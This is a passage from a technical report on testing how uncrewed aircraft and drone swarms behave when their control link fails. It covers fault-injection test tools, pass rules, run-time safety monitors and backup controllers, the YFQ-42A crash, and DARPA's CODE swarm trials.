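An early example, *Avis* (2021), made sensors fail at the moments when the autopilot changed mode, and found ten previously unknown bugs. Two caused crashes, and three made the drone stop responding to its operator and fly away. These bugs appeared only with particular timing, so other methods had missed them.

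*Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues, 2024) describes AITester, a tool that injects flight commands such as climb, hold and descend. It learns by trial and error which sequences make a drone break rules that testers have written. In 100 simulated flights with ArduPilot, it produced 28 different rule violations, compared with 19 for commands chosen at random. It also found four types of fault in the displays of an industrial ground station. In one, the airspeed needle pointed to 240 knots while the scale beside it read about 44.

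The researchers didn't trace the ArduPilot violations to their causes, so the number of violations is not the number of faults. Some of the rules also look too strict. One allows a drone holding position to tilt up to 5 degrees to one side but not at all to the other, so a light breeze could make it break the rule.

SaFUZZ, a program built by Chambers and colleagues, injects flight-mode changes at different times and, in some tests, adds disturbances such as GPS noise. They used it on a search-and-rescue drone system that runs on PX4. Of the 11,160 runs, 77 failed, and the researchers sorted the failures into 11 kinds. Three kinds came from errors in the rules for passing a run, one from a fault in PX4, and seven from real problems with changing mode. The system's developers had found only one of those seven in 18 months of ordinary work, which included thousands of hours of simulation and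 hundreds of flights.

One of the seven is directly relevant to lost-link routines. The drone did not respond to a return-home command during take-off, either in simulation or in flight, because nobody had specified what "return" should mean for a drone that had barely left the ground. The researchers concluded that it should land. A return triggered by a lost link might fail for the same reason, but none of the three sets of tests cut the link, although the team's hazard analysis had listed loss of signal.

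*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most flaws found so far. It used AI agents to read the autopilots' code, suggest possible flaws, write and run a simulated test for each one, and check the flight logs. The agents suggested 428 possible flaws, but the system set aside 235 because testing them required hardware, such as cameras and winches, that the simulator didn't have. After tests and human checks of the rest, 105 previously unknown flaws remained. Eight were in safeguards, and 29 were cases in which parts of the software held conflicting information about the state of the flight.

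Several of these flaws could disrupt a lost-link routine. PX4 sometimes switched to hold mode after a pause command, but the drone kept flying towards its next waypoint. It also didn't reliably recheck a stored mission when an operator added a no-fly zone, so the drone could fly into the zone. If the operator changed the altitude of the home point in flight, the drone could circle a waypoint indefinitely because it no longer detected that it had arrived.

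Badly chosen control settings can have a similar effect. *RouthSearch* (2025) found that they made a drone in ArduPilot's return-home mode circle endlessly, never getting close enough to its landing point to descend. This is another reason to test a vehicle with the settings it will have in service.

These programs mostly injected commands, sensor faults and settings. It would be fairly simple to extend them to cut the link before, during and after each command, which would test the lost-link routines much more directly.

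### Measurements and pass rules

A test that checked only the reported mode would miss PX4's pause fault. Testers therefore need to take several measurements in each run and to write down a pass rule for each one beforehand. The figures below are only examples, because real limits depend on the vehicle, the airspace and the official requirements covered later.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Example of a pass rule |
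|---|---|---|
| Routine chosen | Compare the mode and the actual path with the routine specified for that phase | The specified routine starts, and no other |
| Time to act | Time from the true start of the loss to the first required action | Between 10 and 11 seconds, for a 10-second timeout |
| Largest departure from the route | Track the vehicle by radar or a separate tracker | Never more than 200 metres |
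| Messages lost | Number every message and compare those sent with those received, in each direction | Losses match the script |
| Operator's awareness | Ask the operator what the vehicle is doing and what it will do next | Both answers correct within 15 seconds of the declaration |

The reaction time needs a minimum as well as a maximum, because a vehicle that reacts too early has falsely declared a loss. One rule in *SAFLITE* (2024) sets only a maximum, requiring the safety routine to start within a set time after GPS is lost. A vehicle that started the routine after every brief interruption would also satisfy this rule.

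Testers should record the largest departure from the route rather than the average. An aircraft that strays 500 metres for 10 seconds of a 30-minute flight has an average departure of less than 3 metres, but it may have crossed a border.

The count of lost messages is mainly a check on whether the test ran as planned. If the equipment dropped fewer messages than scripted, or cut the link after the intended phase had ended, the run is invalid and should count as neither a pass nor a failure. Chambers and colleagues sorted their runs into passes, failures and invalid runs with a decision tree, which took about six hours to draw up and another hour or two to correct. In their tests, a drone could fail even if it completed its mission, for example if the operator had told it to stop and hover.

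Measuring awareness requires human participants, which makes testing slow and expensive. Chambers and Agrawal (2023), in *HIFuzz*, suggest testing first with simulated operators, then with real people in a safe setting, and finally in real flights. They found that each level helped reveal weaknesses in a different way. In link-loss tests, operators shouldn't know when the cut is coming, or the test will measure how fast they react to a cut they expect.

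### The objection that scripted loss is too tidy

A script contains only the link losses its writers thought of. In service, a link may fade, come back for a second and fail again in one direction while the operator is switching control stations. An operator's action also played a part in the Fire Scout's flight towards Washington.

One option is to cut the link at random times. Netflix made this approach famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random to check that its services keep working. But according to *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026), engineers who do this kind of testing now start from a specific hypothesis about how the system will behave instead of injecting faults at random.

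Cutting the link at planned moments can expose a fault in fewer runs than cutting it at random. Suppose a fault appears only if the link fails within a particular half-second of a 60-second take-off. A random cut has a 1 in 120 chance of exposing it, so testers need 358 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Cutting the link at half-second intervals finds it within 120 runs. If testers suspect, as in *Avis*, that changes of mode are the weak points, they may need only a few runs. Random cuts are still worth including for faults that nobody suspects, provided that the software saves each sequence so that engineers can repeat it.

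Testers can also replay dropouts recorded in the field. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a tool called Surrealist that recreates real drone flights in simulation and generates harder versions of them. Link recordings could be treated the same way. But a recording only shows how the signal changed along the original flight path. If the aircraft in the test climbs to regain contact, a replay based on time will keep the link down even though the climb would have restored it. The simulator therefore has to calculate the signal from the aircraft's current position, as *FlyNetSim* does.

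Accident reports are another source of messy test cases. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models propose test scenarios from a collection of 205 drone incidents, and people checked the scenarios before the simulator ran them. This widens the range of cases but has the same gaps as public accident records.

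The objection is strong against a trial with a single clean cut, but much weaker against a large set of scripts with varied timing, directions and second faults. Engineers also need repeatable runs to confirm that they have fixed a problem. Live interference is still the best way to find losses that nobody thought to script. If testers record the signal and the aircraft's position throughout those flights, they can turn each surprise into a script and rerun it after every software change.

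## Showing that a vehicle stays within its limits unsupervised

Trials can expose ways a vehicle breaks its limits, but they can't cover every situation it may meet while out of contact. Engineers can therefore add a *run-time monitor*, simple software that tracks the vehicle during the mission and triggers a safe action when the vehicle is about to break a limit. A monitor can only check limits defined in quantities the vehicle can measure.

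### Limits that software can check

A crew would understand the instruction "stay in the exercise area and come home safely", but software needs something more exact. For an imaginary armed patrol aircraft, the limits might become this rule, which the monitor checks many times a second:

link lost → (inside *A*) ∧ (altitude ≤ 3,000 m) ∧ (altitude ≥ 500 m ∨ inside *L*) ∧ (speed ≤ 70 m/s) ∧ (fuel ≥ *F* + reserve) ∧ (time since loss ≤ 90 min ∨ landed) ∧ (weapons safe)

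The arrow means "then", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". *A* is the permitted area, *L* is the landing zone, and *F* is the fuel needed to get home from the current position. Without the exception for *L*, the rule would forbid the aircraft from landing.

Each term still needs a definition. Altitude could mean height above sea level or above the ground, and speed could mean speed through the air or over the ground, which can differ by 15 metres a second in a wind of that speed. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), engineers usually define an area as a polygon, a rectangle of latitudes and longitudes, or a point and a distance.

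A rule that checks an average over time can miss a brief climb above the limit. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a rule that warns the operator when the average altitude over the last minute exceeds 300. If the unit is metres, an aircraft that spends 50 seconds at 250 metres and 10 seconds at 500 averages 292 metres and sets off no warning.

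A monitor also needs to measure how close the vehicle is to each limit. Engineers can write each limit as a margin that stays positive while the vehicle is within the limit, such as altitude minus minimum altitude, and then track the smallest margin. Comparing margins requires a common unit, such as the time left before the vehicle reaches the limit. An aircraft 200 metres above its minimum altitude and descending at 10 metres a second will reach that altitude in 20 seconds. If it is also 900 metres from a boundary and approaching it at 50 metres a second, it will reach the boundary in 18 seconds, so the boundary is the more urgent limit even though it is further away.

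### How a backup controller takes over

The aviation standard for such monitors is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft whose software is too complex to certify in the usual way. The method, *run-time assurance*, surrounds that software with simpler parts that engineers have checked thoroughly:

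1. An *input manager* checks the incoming data. It flags impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements with each other.
2. The complex software proposes a command, such as continuing straight ahead.
3. A *safety monitor* predicts whether the aircraft is about to leave its limits.
4. If so, a switch disconnects the complex software and connects a *recovery function*, a simple, trusted backup controller that might climb or turn away.
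5. Once the complex software's behaviour is acceptable again, the monitor may reconnect it.

The US Air Force already uses this arrangement on F-16s to prevent crashes into the ground, with a human pilot in place of the complex software. The system takes control when impact is imminent and returns it to the pilot when the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit, so designers set a *trigger threshold* some distance inside it. The recovery function takes over when the aircraft crosses the threshold, and the arrangement has failed if the aircraft crosses the limit itself. A threshold too far inside the limit would interrupt safe flying, so ASTM recommends defining an acceptable rate of false alarms. It also recommends preventing rapid switching between the two controllers, which is similar to the problem hysteresis solves in link detection.

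The arrangement protects the aircraft only where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can solve it. ASTM defines this *coverage* as

*D*<sub>RTA</sub> = *D*<sub>RF</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>M</sub>

where *D*<sub>M</sub> is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor works, *D*<sub>RF</sub> is the set in which at least one recovery function works, and ∩ means the overlap. Designers must make sure that nobody relies on the arrangement outside that overlap.

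Losing the link can shrink the overlap, because ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function. The test jets in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* have a monitor that hands control from a neural network to a safety pilot on board. If an uncrewed aircraft's only recovery function is its remote operator, it has no coverage once the uplink fails, even if its monitor still works. Testers should calculate coverage separately for the lost-link state, leaving out every recovery function that needs the link.

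### Where the turn has to start

The trigger threshold for a boundary depends mainly on how much room the aircraft needs to turn. In a level turn, the radius is

*R* = *v*² / (*g* tan φ)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and φ is the bank angle. At 50 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 440 metres. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs that much room to turn parallel to it. If it takes two seconds to react, it covers another 100 metres first, so the turn must start at least 540 metres before the line.

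Those two seconds have to cover every delay between the sensor reading and the established turn, including the time the aircraft takes to roll into its bank. ASTM requires designers to measure and account for such delays.

Navigation error adds to the margin. If the aircraft could be 30 metres closer to the line than its software calculates, the turn must start at 570 metres. Wind can add much more. If a 10-metre-a-second wind blows towards the boundary, the aircraft drifts throughout the manoeuvre and has to turn through about 102 degrees instead of 90 before it stops getting closer. The turn then takes nearly 16 seconds, and the total margin, including navigation error, rises to about 740 metres.

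Speed matters most because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed. At 100 metres a second, with no wind or navigation error, the aircraft would have to start its turn almost 2 kilometres before the line.

These figures are for an aircraft flying straight at the boundary. One approaching at 30 degrees to the line needs only about 110 metres in still air if it turns away from the line, so a fixed 540-metre threshold would often interrupt it needlessly. A monitor can recalculate the threshold continuously, but ASTM warns that changing thresholds may be imprecise and need an extra safety margin. Reversing course at 50 metres a second also takes a width of about 880 metres, so an aircraft in a narrower corridor can't do it at this bank angle without leaving the corridor.

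### A monitor on an F-16

A monitor can detect a trap like that corridor by predicting the whole backup manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such a monitor, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately began a level 180-degree turn, then finds the smallest margin *h* along that path.

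Guardrails blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly. The backup turn's share of control is

λ = e<sup>−β*h*</sup>

where β controls how early the backup starts to take effect. If engineers set β so that the backup has a 10 per cent share at a margin of 10 seconds, it has half at 3 seconds and full control at zero.

The team flew 14 test points in five flights in September 2024. Pilots tried to break through a boundary, a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 metres) and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 metres), and Guardrails kept the aircraft inside them. But the aircraft slightly exceeded its 4 *g* acceleration limit, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the team's model assumed. It also bobbed up and down near the floor while the pilot tried to fly below it.

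The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The flights are good evidence that the model was accurate enough for these manoeuvres. But a human was flying, so the flights didn't test how Guardrails would handle a software pilot's mistakes. They also didn't test a lost link. The researchers left the pilot some control near the limits, and they expect a stronger backup to reduce the bobbing. An aircraft without a pilot on board could use the stronger version from the start.

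If the backup also fails, test ranges can end the flight as a separate last resort. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) explains that the US military's systems for this, mainly on missiles, still depend on line-of-sight radio. The radio horizon is typically 40 to 60 kilometres away, so a lost-link trial beyond it could leave the range unable to end the flight.

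The recommended approach is to put the decision to terminate on board the vehicle, as NASA and the US Space Force have done for space launches. The onboard unit has several satellite navigation receivers, inertial sensors and duplicate firing circuits, and it compares the vehicle's position with a stored boundary. Termination components must be 99.9 per cent reliable with 95 per cent confidence.

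### Stream monitoring at the German Aerospace Center

Researchers at Saarland University and the German Aerospace Center made an early attempt to write a wide range of such rules for uncrewed aircraft. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) describes about a year of work with the centre's ARTIS research fleet, whose newest aircraft weighed up to 85 kilograms. Their monitor treats each sensor's output as a continuous stream of values and calculates further streams from it. The memory it needs is fixed in advance, so it can't run out during a long flight.

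One rule compares the distance the aircraft has moved since the last reading, according to satellite navigation, with the distance expected from its measured speed. If the satellite distance is more than a metre greater, the monitor reports a jump in position. This would catch a sudden false position but could miss one that drifts slowly, so a trial with false positions needs to include both kinds. Other rules cover fuel, the time taken to land and changes between mission states.

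The team ran the rules on recorded data and on a flight computer connected to a simulator, where the monitor barely affected the timing of the other software. They didn't test the monitor in free flight, and there was no backup controller to act on the problems it reported.

Baumeister and colleagues later applied the method to aircraft, spending three years developing monitors with Volocopter, a German maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft. They applied rules to flight logs, simulations, real flight hardware and test flights of the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms, though not every monitor reached the flight stage. The team found that the rules could stay the same at each stage, with changes only to the software connecting them to the aircraft. This saves engineers from having to recheck rules they would otherwise rewrite between simulation and flight.

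In *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries*, Finkbeiner, Hirschler and colleagues (2026) gave the monitor access to outside data, such as obstacle maps and live weather. In one test, 190 searches through records of 1.7 million power-line poles took 3 milliseconds in total with a specialised search method and 250 seconds with a general-purpose database. In another, they reduced the bandwidth of a connection to a weather service and then cut the connection. The monitor kept running and flagged late answers and failed requests.

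A vehicle that loses its link stops receiving weather updates. If a rule depends on live weather, the designer has to specify in advance whether the vehicle should use the last known weather, assume the worst or turn back. The vehicle can still apply rules that use maps stored on board, though the maps may become outdated.

### Checking the monitor itself

A faulty monitor could miss a breach or take over when nothing is wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes validating a monitor from verifying it. Engineers *validate* a monitor by checking that its rule expresses what people want, and *verify* it by checking that the finished program implements the rule correctly.

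NASA uses a system called Copilot to turn monitoring rules into C code. After each translation, a tool called CopilotVerifier tries to prove that the rule and the code give the same output for every possible series of inputs. It exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one in a function that gives the sign of a number. For an input of zero, the rule gave 0 and the code gave 1. Its developers also used CopilotVerifier to verify monitors that NASA flew on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

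The proof assumes that the compiler correctly turns C into machine code, that the tool correctly models what the code does, and that the function the monitor calls when it triggers is safe. On an aircraft without a link, that function might start the backup turn, so separate evidence is needed that the turn is safe.

Such a proof also cannot show that the rule itself was right. The fuel rule that Adolf and colleagues published calculates the share of fuel *used* since the start, but it warns that fuel is below half capacity when that share is less than 0.5. As printed, it would give all its low-fuel warnings at the start of the flight. The error may exist only in the printed version, but even a perfect translator would reproduce it. Testers could find it within seconds by running the rule on a recording of an ordinary flight.

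Different kinds of evidence therefore support different claims:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the monitor's code | The code matches the rule for every input | That the rule is right or the sensors are accurate |
| Proof of the backup manoeuvre | The vehicle stays within its limits in the mathematical model | That the real vehicle, wind and delays match the model |
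| Simulation | How the complete system behaves in many chosen cases | What happens in other cases, or where the simulator is wrong |
| Flights that deliberately approach a limit | The real sensors, software and controls work together in those cases | How they cope with rare combinations of faults |
| Flight hours without a breach | Breaches are uncommon in that kind of flying | That the monitor works, if it never had to act |

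The last row is the easiest to overrate. If an aircraft flies for 1,000 hours in the middle of a large area, it will probably never cross its boundary, even without a monitor. A record with no breaches would support a breach rate below about one in 330 hours, but only for similar flights (the section on ships and submarines explains the arithmetic). Operators should also record how often the monitor triggered and how close the vehicle came to each limit. Fifty deliberate approaches to the boundary without a link would give more evidence about the monitor than those 1,000 hours.

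### Learned software and limits that nobody can measure

A monitor that checks only position, altitude and speed doesn't depend on how the main software works, so it can guard a neural network as well as an ordinary autopilot. But the backup controller has to cope with whatever state the network leaves the aircraft in. The Guardrails turn, for example, is designed for an upright aircraft, and a learned controller could roll the aircraft upside down. Engineers can't find all such states by reading a network's code, so they have to search for them in simulation. The monitor then has to intervene before the aircraft reaches one.

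Coverage is harder still when a limit depends on recognising something. To keep a vessel 200 metres from other boats, the monitor has to detect them. If it uses the same camera and neural network as the main software, it will miss the same boats. If it has its own network, engineers have to show that this second network is reliable. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that when a monitor has to make decisions under uncertainty, assuring it may be at least as difficult as assuring the function it guards. A simpler rule, such as staying 200 metres from anything the radar detects, is easier to check, but it will cause more false alarms, and the vessel could still come too close to small boats that the radar misses.

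Some limits can't be measured. No sensor can directly measure whether a person is a civilian, for example, so a monitor can't check a rule against attacking civilians. It can check substitutes: that the vehicle is inside an approved area, that the time is within an approved period, and that an operator approved the target recently. A strike could meet all three conditions and kill civilians. (A later section covers the legal limits on targets.) After the link fails, the monitor can still block any action that needs a new approval.

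### The YFQ-42A crash

A monitor and its backup controller can also fail together if both use the same wrong information about the vehicle. A recent crash illustrates the danger, though it was not a link-loss accident. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

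The fault was in the YFQ-42A's autopilot, not its "AI pilot". The autopilot handles basic flying, while separate mission software chooses manoeuvres and sends them to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design for this prototype.

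The review's published conclusion doesn't explain how the miscalculation brought the aircraft down, but a wrong weight could defeat a safety system. An aircraft's stall speed, below which its wings can't hold it up, rises with the square root of its weight. Suppose the software calculates a stall speed of 44 metres a second in level flight. In a 30-degree bank this rises to about 47, so the boundary turn at 50 metres a second looks safe. If the aircraft is actually 20 per cent heavier than the software assumes, its stall speed in the turn is about 52 metres a second. The aircraft would then stall during the turn, even if the monitor detected the boundary correctly and started the turn on time.

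A proof or simulation that used the same wrong weight would not reveal the problem. Engineers need an independent check, such as comparing the aircraft's acceleration on the runway with the acceleration predicted from the engine's thrust and the assumed weight. If the two disagree, the aircraft can abandon the take-off while it still has enough runway to stop. Testers should also load wrong values for weight and centre of gravity in simulation, and record whether the software detects them before take-off.

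General Atomics changed the software and resumed flights on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response supported the service's policy of accepting risks in testing to avoid them in operations. The aircraft has since launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). Releasing a missile reduces an aircraft's weight and can move its centre of gravity, so the autopilot needs correct values for both throughout the flight as well as at take-off.

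## Groups of drones that carry on without commands

A drone flying alone that loses contact with its operator has only its stored instructions and its own sensors. Drones in a group may still receive messages from each other, since they are often much closer to each other than to the control station. They can use those messages to divide the remaining work and to cover for a member that crashes. But the links between drones can also fail, and a group that splits can end up following two conflicting plans.

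### Bidding for tasks

The simplest shared plan is a fixed list of tasks for each drone, loaded before launch. It needs no messages in flight, but if a drone crashes, its tasks go undone. Many designs therefore let drones reassign tasks by bidding. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) outlines the most common method, the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm, which alternates between two phases. In the first, each drone claims the tasks that suit it best and attaches a bid to each, such as its flight time to the task. In the second, the drones exchange claims with their neighbours, and if two have claimed the same task, the drone with the better bid keeps it.

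This produces a plan without conflicts as long as the messages eventually reach every drone. Suppose six drones, A to F, are searching a valley when a ridge cuts off E and F from the other four. All six have the same unclaimed task on their lists, photographing a bridge. Each drone bids its flight time in minutes, and the lowest bid wins.

| Drones in contact | Bids | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6, 9, 11, 14 | A |
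| E, F | 4, 7 | E |
| All six, if the ridge were not there | 6, 9, 11, 14, 4, 7 | E |

Drones A and E both set off, although each part of the group applied the rule correctly to the bids it had. If contact returns after three minutes, E is one minute from the bridge and A is three minutes away, so A gives up the task after three wasted minutes of flight. If contact returns after ten minutes, both drones have photographed the bridge. The duplicated flight wastes only fuel, but a duplicated attack could not be undone.

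A split can also cause the group to drop a task. Suppose E claims a second task before the split, then runs low on fuel and turns for home, and F has no time to take over. The other four still list E as the owner, so they leave the task alone. Designers could make a claim lapse after five minutes of silence, but the four would then duplicate any job that E and F were still doing at that point. A longer wait would reduce duplication but leave dropped tasks unattended for longer, a trade-off similar to that of the lost-link timeout.

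Clusters of computers often avoid duplication with a majority rule, under which only a part containing more than half the members may make new decisions. Here the group of four could send A, while E, the closest drone, would have to leave the bridge alone. If the drones split three and three, neither half could send one. The rule is reasonable for actions that can't be undone, but strict for taking photographs.

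### What simulations show about broken contact

*CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) simulated groups of drones that were split for most of a mission. Between 6 and 16 drones delivered medicine and food across a 10-kilometre square, with three tasks per drone and radios that reached only 250 metres. In a typical mission, pairs of drones came within range about 15 times, for a median of 12 seconds.

Drones that fixed their plan at launch completed about 60 per cent of the tasks possible in the time available. Letting them bid for tasks again during the flight, using an existing method, added 12 percentage points. New rules added another 7, bringing the total to about 80 per cent. With perfect contact, the older methods completed between 80 and 93 per cent, so by replanning whenever they could, the drones recovered much of what they had lost to imperfect contact.

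One of the new rules penalizes tasks far from a drone's starting point, so separated drones are less likely to choose the same one. Another lets a drone that is within about 50 metres of its task keep it, even if another drone makes a better bid. Without this rule, two groups that meet can pass a task back and forth as the bids change, and the drone that loses it may be too late to do any other. Drones that meet also merge their lists of completed tasks.

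The simulation left out some difficulties of real operations. Every drone had the full list of tasks from the start, none crashed or ran out of energy, and each could tell on arrival if a task was already finished. In a real attack, a drone sent to hit a vehicle might not be able to tell that another had already hit it.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) examined lost messages instead of limited range. In one experiment, four simulated robots stayed still while they tried to agree on which of them would visit each of ten targets. The table shows how many attempts out of 100 produced a complete plan that then stayed unchanged.

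| Method | How the robots agree | No messages lost | Half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | Bid for tasks and compare bids | 98 | 9 |
| PI | Compare how much each task adds to a route | 70 | 3 |
| DGA | Exchange and improve plans for the whole team | 100 | 4 |
| HIPC | Predict the other robots' choices, then compare plans | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | Each robot calculates the whole plan by itself | 100 | 100 |

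DMCHBA got its perfect score under easy conditions. The robots had identical information and made identical calculations, so they had no bids to lose. During a mission, their information diverges as they miss messages, and a robot that doesn't hear that a target is finished may still go there. When the robots moved, DMCHBA averaged 1.7 repeat visits per mission across 24 conditions with poor communication, compared with about 1.35 for HIPC and DGA. The simulation also never lost the messages that prevent collisions, so it did not test whether robots with bad links would run into each other.

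*Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* found that many auction methods perform similarly when communication is perfect but degrade in different ways as it gets worse. A trial with good communication is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them.

Silence is harder to interpret in a group than on a single link, because a silent drone may have crashed or may only be out of range. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), simulated drones held positions in a pattern, and survivors moved into important gaps when destroyed drones' claims stopped arriving. After half the drones were destroyed, the survivors rebuilt 90 per cent of the high-priority part of the pattern in 96 per cent of runs. A version of the bidding method repaired it faster. Both methods assume that a silent drone is gone. If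 half the group had only flown behind a ridge, each half would have started filling the other's places.

Groups with a leader have a similar problem. In the swarm design from *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), each cut-off part elects its own leader and keeps its own copy of the task list. Both parts can then keep working, but there are two leaders when they meet. *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025) requires one leader to step down when the two are close enough for a single drone to relay messages between them. A test should check that the drones also drop any of the former leader's orders that conflict with the new plan.

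### DARPA's CODE trials

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme ran what are still the main public flight trials of a group of drones out of contact with its operators. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, with up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft. A human commander gave the group its objectives. Testers then denied it communications and GPS for long periods while it searched for planned and unexpected targets protected by simulated air defences and made simulated attacks on them.

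In February 2019, six live RQ-23 Tigersharks flew four demonstration runs at Yuma with up to 14 virtual aircraft, according to DARPA (2019). Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* puts the number of virtual aircraft at 24, the figure DARPA gave for the 2018 series.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the test network, called the White Force Network. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes how it worked in earlier flights at China Lake, California, in April and May 2017. These were *live-virtual-constructive* trials, which combined real aircraft (live), simulated aircraft running the actual CODE software (virtual), and elements such as tanks and jammers that existed only as computer models (constructive).

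On a live aircraft, all data entering or leaving the CODE software passed through the network's software. A computer on the ground calculated which aircraft were within range of an imaginary jammer. The network's software on board then removed or delayed their incoming messages before CODE could process them. It could also insert messages from virtual teammates and sightings of imaginary targets. It had to do this more than 50 times a second, because out-of-date information could make an aircraft act on different information from its teammates.

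Simulating the loss of GPS was harder, because the autopilot still needed a true position to fly safely. The network gave only CODE a false position, which drifted further and further from the true one, and adjusted CODE's commands to match. If CODE's position was 200 metres too far east, the network moved each waypoint 200 metres west before passing it to the autopilot. The aircraft then flew where it would have flown with a real error of that size.

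Two further devices protected the aircraft. One blocked any command not on an approved list. The other disconnected CODE if the ordinary control link failed for longer than a set time, leaving the aircraft to its proven lost-link procedure. CODE therefore never controlled an aircraft that had really been out of contact for long in the 2017 flights. This was sensible for a developmental test, but the flights did not test the handover from the ordinary lost-link procedure to CODE that a service version would need.

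The network recorded each aircraft's position relative to the jammers, its waypoints, its condition and incoming command messages. Scheidt and colleagues say these records helped to confirm that the intended jamming had taken place and to compare two competing versions of CODE. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) identifies the competing teams as Lockheed Martin's and Raytheon's, and reports that DARPA chose Raytheon to finish the work.

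None of these accounts gives the comparison, or any scores from 2018 or 2019. They leave out how many tasks the group completed with and without communications, how many it duplicated or dropped, whether any aircraft broke a limit, and how long the aircraft took to agree again after contact returned. Even with full scores, four runs would be weak evidence, because four runs without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate was below 53 per cent.

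It is also unclear how difficult the opposition was. According to I-Connect007, DARPA's plan for the final phase included "an active, unpredictable adversary". The announcements describe unexpected targets and threats, but not whether anyone controlled them to outwit the drones. The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA scaled the simulated threats to match, but the faster aircraft would travel about ten times as far during the same loss of contact.

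### Carry on or go back to the routine

DARPA says CODE aircraft that lose contact carry on with the commander's last intent and work out together how to achieve it, whereas drones previously reverted to their last programmed mission, usually a stored lost-link routine.

Like most fixed routines, the older rule is predictable and easy to test. Its main weakness is that it gives an enemy an easy defence, because jamming the link can send the whole group home. Six aircraft returning to the same holding point at once also need a way to stay apart.

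CODE's rule removes that reward for jamming and lets the group use the abilities its members still have. If one drone has lost its camera and another is short of fuel, they can swap tasks. But the commander's intent may be out of date, and drones running the same software can all make the same mistake.

The disagreement matters most for decisions that normally need approval. DARPA's *CODE* describes a group that recommends actions to a supervisor, who approves or rejects them. The supervisor can't do this when the link fails. In the 2018 series, aircraft that had lost the link went on to engage unexpected targets in simulation, so they were not limited to tasks the commander already knew about. CODE's rule can therefore conflict with an earlier section's suggestion that losing the link should not give a vehicle new places to go or things to act on.

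Carrying on seems the better choice for searching or relaying messages, provided that the commander limits the permission to a set area and time. The older rule is safer for actions that need fresh approval. One group can use both, for example by searching a valley until 14:00, reporting any new target when contact returns, and then going home.

A group also needs limits that still work when its drones lose contact with each other. A drone cut off from half the group can't check a rule such as "no more than three aircraft over the town". Before launch, designers can replace that rule with one each drone can check alone, such as "only drones A, B and C may enter".

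### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. By February 2026, two companies had started "semi-autonomous" flight tests of their mission software, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026). Collins was testing its software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A (one of which crashed that April), and Shield AI was testing its software on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Both companies' software uses a common government-owned interface, so that the Air Force can buy software separately from aircraft.

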